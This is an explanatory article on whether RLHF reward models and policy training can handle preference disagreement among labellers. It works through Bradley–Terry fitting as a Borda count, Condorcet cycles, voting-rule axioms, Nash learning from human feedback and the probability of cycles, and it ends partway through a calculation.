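# Can RLHF with a reward model produce randomised responses that are robust to disagreement?

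## What does a standard RLHF pipeline learn, and what does it output?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. Older forms of reinforcement learning need an engineer to write the goal as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning a goal from comparisons between behaviours. Early applications were simulated robots and video games, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the method famous.

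RLHF assigns one score to each response and trains a language model to score highly, even when the people judging the responses disagree. When people disagree, game theory and voting theory sometimes recommend a probability distribution over several responses, chosen so that people do not on average prefer any alternative to it. Whether RLHF can produce such a distribution depends on what information about the disagreement each stage of training preserves.

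RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which turns a model of web text into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three parts: instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. No program can check an answer to a disputed public question, so preference fine-tuning probably matters a good deal for such questions.

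### From comparisons to a score

Most later pipelines follow the one for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate such responses on about 13,000 prompts. A policy is a model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and this trained model, before any preference training, served as the reference policy.

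Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 labels, each recording which of two responses was ranked higher. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They built it from a language model by removing the final layer, so that it produced a score instead of words.

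Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response y to response y′ is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by one, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by two, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts r to make people's labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all labelled pairs, where y_w is the response preferred to y_l. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

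A figure of 70% in this model can mean that one person would choose y seven times out of ten, or that 70% of people would always choose y and the other 30% never would. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the second meaning and defines the preference as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y. The formula works equally well for both meanings, so they are easy to confuse.

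The InstructGPT data could not have settled which reading was right. Training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but most comparisons got a label from only one contractor because of cost, so there was no way to tell whether a second person would have preferred the other response. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that where contractors disagree, aligning to the average preference "may not be desirable". They also trained reward models on four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 72.4% for the labellers used in training and 69.6% for the others. This small drop is good evidence that the score captures tastes the contractors shared, but it is little help in judging how the score handles questions that split them.

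### From a score to a policy

In the last stage the model responds to fresh prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model that chases the score alone drifts towards text that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

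The first term is the average reward of responses from the policy π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. The divergence is zero when π matches the reference policy π_ref, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The KL weight τ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. A large τ keeps the model near its starting point, while full optimisation means letting τ go to zero.

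*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers. Nothing in the reward term favours variety, so unless responses tie for the top score, any variety that remains after training is due to the penalty.

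The same authors are better known for a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which each response keeps its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Rafailov and colleagues run that formula backwards and read the reward off the policy:

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

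Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, the last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( τ log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − τ log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, using the labels directly. The policy still implicitly defines a reward, and that reward still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so DPO has the same problem of reducing a divided public's preferences to one score.

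Two-stage RLHF and DPO produce equally good policies if they have unlimited data, exact optimisation, a reward model that can represent the true reward, and a policy model that can represent the optimal policy (*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, 2025). Real networks cannot represent every distribution, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that the equivalence can fail for this reason. It proposes a variant, AuxDPO, to match what the two-stage pipeline achieves.

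Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make the stronger claim that the equivalence fails whenever the reference policy favours the less preferred response strongly enough. If 73% of people prefer y_w to y_l (a reward gap of one), τ is one, and the reference policy gives y_l ten times the probability of y_w, the optimal RLHF policy still gives y_l about 3.7 times the probability of y_w. DPO shares this defect. With unlimited data, its loss is lowest when the implied reward gap equals the true one, which gives the same policy as RLHF, whichever response that policy favours. The example is therefore evidence against the KL penalty in both methods more than against their equivalence. Yang and colleagues argue more convincingly that DPO's gradients weaken as training proceeds, so a real run may stall before it reaches the optimum.

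### Every language model is already a lottery

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, roughly a word or part of a word, given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore has a probability distribution over responses both before and after preference training. Training determines what that distribution is, and RLHF does not have to add randomness.

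A pure policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, and a mixed policy gives two or more responses with positive probability. By this definition, nearly every language model is mixed, because the usual output layer gives every token a positive probability. But only differences in substance matter for disagreement, so a model that always recommends the same course of action in different words counts as pure here. A model that always lists the same three courses of action is also pure, because the list is one response.

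The operator also affects how random the responses are by setting the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities when it generates text. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, whatever distribution it learned. In a summarisation test by Rafailov and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO-trained model did best at temperature zero, where it beat human-written summaries 57% of the time. The DPO model reached about 61% at the same setting. Such results give developers a reason to reduce randomness, though they provide little evidence about questions on which the public is split.

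### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what their city should do about traffic in the centre, and the chatbot has three possible responses. Response y1 recommends charging cars to enter, y2 recommends making buses cheaper with taxpayers' money, and y3 recommends changing nothing. The numbers that follow are made up for this example.

- 45% of people rank y1 over y2 over y3. They want less traffic and think a charge works best.
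- 30% rank y2 over y3 over y1. They like the buses and would sooner put up with traffic than pay a charge.
- 25% rank y3 over y1 over y2. They want no change, but if the city must act, they prefer a measure that raises money to one that costs it.

Each person has a coherent ranking of the responses from best to worst. The problem arises when people compare the responses two at a time.

| Comparison | Who prefers the first response | Share | Margin |
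|---|---|---|---|
| y1 against y2 | the 45% and the 25% | 70% | +40 points |
| y2 against y3 | the 45% and the 30% | 75% | +50 points |
| y3 against y1 | the 30% and the 25% | 55% | +10 points |

The margin is the share preferring the first response minus the share preferring the second. All three margins are positive, so a majority prefers the charge to the buses, the buses to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the charge. This is a Condorcet cycle, so no response is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that a majority prefers to each of the others.

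The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a pattern, because under its formula odds multiply along a chain. Odds of 7 to 3 for y1 over y2 and 3 to 1 for y2 over y3 imply odds of 7 to 1 for y1 over y3, or 87.5%, but the true share is 45%. Fitting the model still produces a reward for each of the three responses. With ample data and no limits on the reward function, these rewards rank responses by their Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against responses from the comparison data. But any ranking gets at least one of the three majorities wrong.

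A pure policy can be enough even when preferences contain a cycle. If a majority prefers a fourth response to each of the three in the cycle, always giving the fourth response is safe, even though the cycle remains. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies a game in which two players each choose a policy and people's preferences decide the payoff. It proves that, leaving ties aside, the game has an equilibrium in pure policies if and only if a Condorcet winner exists.

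Researchers compare policies by win rate, the share of people who prefer a draw from one policy to a draw from another, with identical responses counting as half. Always giving y1 has a win rate of 45% against its strongest rival, which is always giving y3. The worst case is 30% for y2 and 25% for y3. A policy that gives each response a third of the time has a win rate of (50 + 30 + 55) / 3, or 45%, against a rival that always gives y1, so it is no safer than always giving y1. Randomising helps only with the right probabilities, which maximal lotteries provide because their win rate against every other distribution is at least one half.

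### Expressing a mixture, finding it, and trusting it

People often conflate three separate questions about RLHF and disagreement: whether a system can express a mixture of responses, whether training finds that mixture, and whether the mixture comes with any guarantee.

A language model policy can represent any probabilities over y1, y2 and y3 almost exactly, but a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a preference cycle. The KL penalty may still keep a policy trained on those scores mixed. The proportions would then depend on the scores, τ and the reference policy, and they might be the even split that loses to y1.

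A guarantee has to come from the objective, but putting the win rate there is not sufficient. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses IPO, which maximises the win rate against a fixed opponent and so offers no protection against stronger ones. In the traffic example, if the fixed opponent always gives y3, the best reply is always to give y2, which wins 75% of the time but loses to y1 70% of the time. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) lets the opponent adapt, and trains towards the equilibrium of a game whose payoff is the win rate. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy has a win rate of at least one half against any alternative. With the penalty, the guarantee applies to the penalised payoff rather than to the win rate itself.

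The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that a trained model will reach it. As Cai and colleagues explain, many convergence results concern the average of the policies across all rounds of training. Successive policies could cycle from y1 to y3 to y2 and back while their average converged to the right mixture, so a developer who released the final policy would get something close to a pure policy. Convergence results for the last round are stronger because people normally use the policy from that round.

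Reaching the equilibrium guarantees that no rival will beat the policy, but only under the preferences that defined the game. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A mixture that no rival could beat under their preferences might still lose under those of the model's users.

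## How does a reward model combine people who disagree?

Fitting one reward to people who disagree works like a voting rule. For the Bradley–Terry model, the rule is the Borda count, which ranks responses by their average win rate (Borda score).

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any number at all. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fix a prompt, let D be the distribution that the compared responses come from, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from D, the Bradley–Terry loss is

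L(r) = −E[ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) ]

Now change the reward of one response y and leave the others alone. Some terms in the loss have y as the preferred response and others have it as the rejected one. Together their derivatives come to

∂L / ∂r(y) = D(y) · E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) ]

At the minimum this derivative is zero, so every response in the data satisfies

E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) ] = E_z[ P(y ≻ z) ]

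The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right-hand side is the Borda score of y. So the model predicts every response's average win rate exactly, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong.

Let f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))], where r is the fitted reward. By the previous equation, the Borda score of every response y is f(r(y)). Because σ is strictly increasing, f is too, so one response has a higher Borda score than another if and only if it has a higher reward.

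The proof works only if some set of finite rewards minimises the loss. If everyone prefers y to every other response, the loss keeps falling as r(y) rises, so no finite rewards minimise it.

Halpern and colleagues trace the averaging equation back to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's by more than twenty years. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the preferences, in which case the reward is an estimate of something real. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF, where the data don't record who gave each label. If the labellers have different values, the fitted reward is the outcome of an implicit vote among them, not an estimate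 of a shared opinion.

### The traffic example

In the traffic example, y1 is the charge, y2 is cheaper buses and y3 is no change. If each of the three pairs appears equally often in the comparison data, the Borda count and the fitted rewards are as follows.

| Response | Win rates against the other two | Sum | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.70 + 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| y2 | 0.30 + 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.07 |
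| y3 | 0.25 + 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.27 |

y1 gets the highest reward, although 55% of people prefer y3 to it. Fully optimising this reward would produce a model that always recommends the charge, even though a majority would rather it recommended nothing.

The fitted model predicts that 53% of people prefer y1 to y2, 58% prefer y2 to y3, and 38% prefer y3 to y1. The true figures are 70%, 75% and 55%, so each prediction is about 17 points too low. The errors are equal because each response's errors must cancel for its average to be right, and with three responses they cancel only if the error is the same all the way round the cycle.

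### Missing a response that beats all the others

The Borda count can also go against the majority when preferences contain no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because three of the five people prefer it to both other colours. But the Borda count, which adds up wins over all pairs and people, gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these preferences also puts red first, with rewards of about 0.62 for red, 0.31 for blue and −0.93 for green.

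Red leads only because the data includes green. All five people prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* notes the same risk for a fully optimised policy, which can collapse onto a response that isn't the Condorcet winner.

One argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the strong support of a narrower majority, and many people would want that from a public service. Critics usually complain that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Both views are reasonable, but developers who use the Bradley–Terry loss favour broad acceptability, probably without meaning to.

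### The sample of responses matters

A Borda score is an average over the responses in the data, so it depends on which responses the data include. Suppose the data for the traffic question contain two differently worded versions of y3 instead of one, and people are indifferent between them. The summed win rates become 1.60 for y1, 1.80 for y2 and 1.30 for each version of y3. y2 now ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

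Such near-copies are common because the language model that writes the responses tends to express a few main ideas in many ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of versions of each idea reflects how the developer sampled and filtered responses as much as what people want. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss to make it robust to near-copies.

Leaving out a pair altogether can do more damage. If nobody compares y1 with y3, the remaining data show 70% preferring y1 to y2 and 75% preferring y2 to y3, and the Bradley–Terry model fits both figures perfectly by ranking y1 first. It fits the data equally well with y3 first if nobody compares y2 with y3, and with y2 first if nobody compares y1 with y2. A developer with only one of these datasets could not see the cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this sensitivity to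 the available comparisons a key limitation of RLHF.

### Taking a majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems collect several labels per comparison and keep only the majority's answer, treating the size of the majority as noise. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like routine data cleaning.

After this step, every win rate is either 0 or 1. The Borda theorem still applies, but a response's summed win rate is now the number of other responses it beats by majority, and ranking by that number is Copeland's rule. In the colour example, blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under Copeland's rule because it beats every other response.

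Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that an unrestricted reward model trained this way satisfies several standard conditions if everyone has a complete ranking of the responses. One is Condorcet consistency, which requires a Condorcet winner to get the highest reward. Another is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to reproduce the majority preferences if these form a ranking without cycles. A third is Pareto optimality, which requires one response to get a higher reward than another if everyone prefers it.

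However, Copeland's rule counts a majority of 51% as much as one of 99%. It also helps little when there is a cycle. In the traffic example, each response beats exactly one other, so all three get the same reward. The policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty is then the reference policy, for any positive τ. The model would give varied answers, but people's preferences would not influence the proportions.

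### Does labelling each pair once solve the problem?

Xiao and colleagues also defend ordinary RLHF by explaining why it works so well in practice even though its reward model breaks such basic conditions. They point out that, because of cost, developers usually collect only one label per comparison. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency if exactly one person labels each pair of responses.

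The mathematics is the same as for majority voting. When each pair has only one label, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, so the Borda count and Copeland's rule give the same result. But the "majority" for each pair is then a single person, and the theorem only guarantees agreement with that person's label.

In the colour example, suppose the developer picks a labeller for each of the three pairs by a separate random draw from all five people, so one person may label more than one pair. Red is certain to beat green and has a 40% chance of beating blue, so it wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. Blue has a 60% chance in each of its comparisons, so it wins both 36% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. The fitted reward therefore puts red alone at the top more often than blue, even though blue is the true Condorcet winner and the theorem holds in every case.

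The traffic example has no Condorcet winner. But if a randomly chosen person labels each pair, the three labels will produce an apparent winner 68% of the time (y1 in 31.5% of cases, y2 in 22.5% and y3 in about 14%). A reward model that fits these labels would then give the highest reward to a response that appears to win only because of who happened to label each pair.

InstructGPT's contractors ranked whole sets of responses, so each prompt's labels usually came from one person. A reward model fitted to one such prompt alone would reproduce that contractor's ranking. But a real reward model is trained on thousands of prompts, many of them similar. When different people label similar comparisons and the model treats those comparisons alike, it fits their labels as if they were all for the same pair. The average of those labels approaches the population's win rate, so the fit moves back towards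 the Borda count.

Xiao and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that RLHF respects the majority of a divided public. They acknowledge some of this, calling the consistency "largely incidental" and warning developers who collect several labels per comparison to take care. They suggest the majority vote as a better-founded option. They also show that Pareto optimality can fail under their assumption. If the three labels form a cycle, all three rewards are equal, even though every available label for each pair agrees.

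### What happens when the reward model is limited?

So far, every response could have its own reward. Real reward models compute rewards from features of the text, which restricts the rankings they can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose the reward is proportional to a single feature, and three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2. Then the reward model can only rank the responses from highest value to lowest or from lowest to highest, and the other four rankings are impossible.

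*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. It proves that fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Noothigattu and colleagues had already found violations of pairwise majority consistency, but their result relied on some pairs being compared more often than others. Ge and colleagues' result holds when all pairs are compared equally often.

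The counterexample uses two features. Response a has the values (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). A majority want the sum of the two features to be as high as possible, so they rank a over b over c. The rest want the first feature to be as low as possible, so they rank c over b over a. The best fit makes the reward gap between a and b equal to the gap between b and c. With these values, that requires putting all the weight on the first feature.

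Now add a near-copy of each response, which hardly changes the best weights, and give the copy of c the values (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefers the copy to c because its features have a higher sum. The minority prefers it too, because its first feature is lower. Yet the fitted reward is lower for the copy than for c, since almost all the weight is on the first feature. Everyone prefers the copy and the reward model prefers the original. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof, but they say that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

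*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. When people disagree about a comparison, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, comparisons that are common, or between very different responses, have the most influence on the fitted weights. The comparison on which everyone agreed was between two nearly identical responses, so it had almost no influence.

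A more flexible reward model does not always fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their weights. But their polynomial counterexample needs more responses as the degree grows, and a completely unrestricted reward satisfies Pareto optimality when people have consistent rankings. These theorems are about reward models that are too simple for the set of responses they rank. Whether a reward model with billions of parameters is too simple in this sense is an empirical question.

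Violations of Pareto optimality may also be rare on disputed questions, because large groups are seldom unanimous about anything. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge this, and argue that Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For a divided public, the failure of pairwise majority consistency is more worrying.

### Can a different training method enforce the conditions?

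Ge and colleagues first try a loss that depends only on which response the majority prefers. This restores pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that any linear method that uses only majority preferences must violate Pareto optimality. They then propose leximax Copeland, a rule that fills the ranking one place at a time. For each place, it goes through the remaining responses in order of Copeland score and picks the first one that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both conditions if a linear reward can represent each person's own ranking. But it works through a fixed list of responses, so it departs from ordinary reward model training much more than a new loss function would.

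Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards in an idealised setting where the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction to the linear formula for each response's reward, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions. If the majority preferences form cycles, they discard enough of them to break the cycles. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed model can use only the linear part. The researchers therefore add a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. Although it was designed to avoid violations, this method reduced them by only about 16% compared with an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry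 fit on a dataset with labels from identifiable individuals.

Developers could also choose a voting rule first and then find a loss function to match. This approach assumes that every loss function is an implicit voting rule, an observation that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) applies across machine learning. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes a "soft Copeland" loss, in which the benefit of a larger reward gap levels off and a small penalty on squared gaps keeps the rewards finite.

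The link to Copeland's rule is weaker than the name suggests. An and colleagues prove that for any single pair, the loss is lowest when the response that the majority prefers gets the higher reward, but the same is true of the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their main theorem about Copeland scores would hold for any reward function, because it counts a response's wins using the learned rewards rather than people's preferences. If the benefit levels off sharply and the penalty is negligible, the average loss depends only on the total of the majority margins over pairs where the less popular response gets the higher reward. Minimising that total amounts to using a different rule, Kemeny's, which chooses the ranking that conflicts with as few of people's pairwise choices as possible.

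None of this helps much when the majority preferences form a cycle, because pairwise majority consistency then allows any ranking. In the traffic example, Kemeny's rule contradicts the narrowest majority (the 55% who prefer y3 to y1) and ranks y1 over y2 over y3. Discarding that same majority in Nasipuri and colleagues' method would give the same ranking, which is also the one the Bradley–Terry fit gave.

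### Would richer features help?

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess loss, the gap between its average loss and the lowest possible, into two errors that add up to it exactly. The embedding loss is the error that results when the model's features are too coarse to tell some responses apart, so it has to give them the same reward. The agreement cost is the error that remains, even if the model can tell all responses apart, when no set of rewards matches people's preferences.

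Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the embedding loss but raise the agreement cost, because they reveal cycles in the preferences that coarser features hide. In experiments on three datasets of real preferences, the sum of the two was often lowest for features of intermediate size.

The traffic example suggests, more narrowly, that finer features can raise the agreement cost while lowering the total excess loss. If a reward model cannot distinguish y1 from y3, its best excess loss is about 0.072 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. If it can distinguish all three responses, its best excess loss is 0.058, all of it agreement cost. With unlimited data and no restriction on how the model turns features into rewards, finer features should not raise the total, since the model can always ignore the extra detail. The increases that Dong and colleagues observed probably come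 from limited data or imperfect fitting.

Richer features cannot remove the error caused by the cycle in people's preferences. A model that gave all three traffic responses the same reward would have an excess loss of about 0.073, and even the best possible rewards would eliminate only a fifth of that.

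## How common are preferences that no reward can represent?

No reward can represent a cycle of preferences, and how much this matters depends on how often such cycles occur among the responses a language model might give.

A reward can represent preferences in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, the Bradley–Terry formula must reproduce the exact share of people who prefer one response to the other in every pair. Almost no population meets this condition, because under the formula, the shares for any two pairs among three responses determine the share for the third. In the loose sense, the rewards only have to be higher for the response the majority prefers in each pair. No reward model can represent preferences that don't meet this looser condition, whether or not it uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

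### Which preferences pass the loose test

If no pair is exactly tied, some reward passes the loose test if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, as Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*.

No reward can represent a cycle of majority preferences. If majorities prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1, the rewards would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1), which is impossible.

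For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. We start at any response, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. We can't return to a response we have already visited, because that would complete a cycle, so we must end at a response that beats all the others. We give that response the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. Every response then beats every response with a lower reward, so the rewards match every majority.

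Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Take the shortest cycle and suppose it has more than three responses, with y1 beating y2, y2 beating y3, and so on until the last response, z, beats y1. If z beats y2, dropping y1 leaves a shorter cycle. If y2 beats z, then y1, y2 and z form a cycle of three. Both cases contradict the assumption that the cycle was the shortest. A researcher who knows all the majorities among ten responses therefore only has to check the 120 sets of three for cycles.

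Training may still miss a reward that exists, as the Bradley–Terry fit does in the colour example.

Not every cycle rules out a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that there is exactly one way to divide responses into tiers so that every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a cycle through all its members. Only a cycle in the top tier rules out a Condorcet winner. With three responses, there is a cycle exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With more, cycles are more common than the absence of a Condorcet winner.

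### How likely are cycles in theory?

People can rank three responses in six ways, so the share of people who hold each ranking describes a population's preferences. Liu and colleagues sampled combinations of these shares at random, and about 6% were cyclic. Real populations may be much more or less prone to cycles than these random ones.

There is some reason to expect fewer cycles. A cycle over three responses requires each of them to be somebody's last choice. Suppose nobody ranks y2 last. Then everyone who prefers y1 to y2 ranks y1 over y2 over y3, so if they are a majority, y1 beats both of the others. Likewise, if a majority prefers y3 to y2, y3 beats both of the others. If neither beats y2, y2 is the Condorcet winner. On a question whose answers run from one extreme to another, few people rank the middle answer last, so cycles should be rare. The traffic example can have a cycle because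 each of its three groups has a different last choice.

With more responses, the theorems appear to support a much more pessimistic view. Suppose first that each labeller independently picks a ranking of n responses, with all rankings equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof divides the responses into separate sets of three. With three labellers, each set has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the other sets, so the chance that none of them does is 17/18 multiplied by itself once for each set. This makes a cycle at least 43% likely with 30 responses and at least 84% likely with 100. More labellers don't help. As their number grows, the chance for each set of three settles at about 8.8%.

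Equally likely rankings are unrealistic because some responses are better than others. The Luce model allows for this by giving each response a positive weight λ. A labeller picks each response as their favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle again approaches one exponentially fast, although c₁ and c₂ now depend on the bounds and the number of labellers.

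Condorcet winners disappear more slowly. With m labellers, the chance that one exists shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is 1/√n for three labellers, so having four times as many responses roughly halves the chance. For five labellers the rate is n^(−2/3), and for any even number it is 1/n. Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that the chance would vanish when rankings are equally likely, and in 2022 Sauermann found the exact rate for odd numbers of labellers. Liu and colleagues extend it to the Luce model.

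They conclude that a reward model will very probably fail to capture human preferences, while NLHF will very probably produce a mixed policy.

### Where the cycles in the theorems come from

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about human preferences does not follow from it. The proofs themselves contain the reason.

They describe the Luce model as a race. For each labeller, response i finishes at a random time U_i, which has an exponential distribution with rate λ_i, and the labeller ranks the responses in the order they finish. This produces exactly the rankings of the Luce model. The probability that i finishes before j is

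P(U_i < U_j) = ∫₀^∞ λ_i e^(−λ_i t) · e^(−λ_j t) dt = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j)

The first factor in the integral is the chance density of i finishing at time t, and the second is the chance that j is still running. Now write r_i for log λ_i. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by λ_i gives

λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a large population of people who rank responses this way, the share preferring one response to another is exactly what a Bradley–Terry model predicts. If no two weights are equal, the population has no cycles, the response with the largest weight is its Condorcet winner, and an ordinary reward model could learn all its pairwise preferences from enough data. (A footnote in the paper distinguishes its model from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, but the two use the same formula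 for the probability of a ranking.)

The cycles appear because the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Suppose one response has 1.5 times the weight of another, so that 60% of the population prefers it. The majority among three randomly chosen labellers will prefer the other response 35% of the time. With 101 labellers this falls to about 2%, and with 1,001 to less than one in a billion. A small panel comparing many responses makes many such errors, and some of them will form cycles. If the weights lie between fixed bounds, adding responses also creates more near-ties, where the panel's majority is most likely to be wrong.

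For unequal weights, the proof's lower bound on the probability of a cycle falls sharply as the number of labellers grows. If the largest weight is 1.5 times the smallest, the bound reaches 50% at about 5,100 responses with three labellers, but with eleven it takes more than five trillion. The true probability is higher than this crude bound, but the theorem gives little reason to expect cycles when many people have compared a moderate number of responses.

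In the extreme case, where all rankings are equally likely, the population is split 50–50 on every pair, so it has no majority preferences that could form a cycle. A sample of labellers breaks these ties by chance, so its majorities can form a cycle however many labellers it includes.

The simulations of Condorcet winners have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues used three to six labellers and 100 to 400 responses. One response had up to 1.65 times the weight of each of the others. At that weight, 62% of the population would prefer it to any given rival, making it a clear Condorcet winner in the population. A panel of six labellers would rarely have found it, but with 301 labellers it would beat all 399 rivals more than 99% of the time.

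If the labellers are the only people whose preferences matter, as on a committee, a cycle in their preferences is real. But RLHF labellers usually stand in for a much larger public. Training a policy towards the equilibrium of a small panel's preferences could therefore produce a model that randomises because of sampling error, even when the public has a clear favourite. Hundreds of responses to one question tend to express only a few ideas, so the effective number of responses, n, is smaller than the raw count. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice labellers usually rank only a few responses.

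A large population can have a real cycle only if people differ systematically, as the three groups in the traffic example do. No theorem can establish how often that happens.

### How much of a cycle is noise?

Sampling error also affects attempts to count cycles in real data. Suppose everyone agrees on how to rank three responses, but each label has the same small chance ε of being wrong. The three labels form a cycle if exactly one particular label is wrong or if the other two are, and the total probability is

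ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

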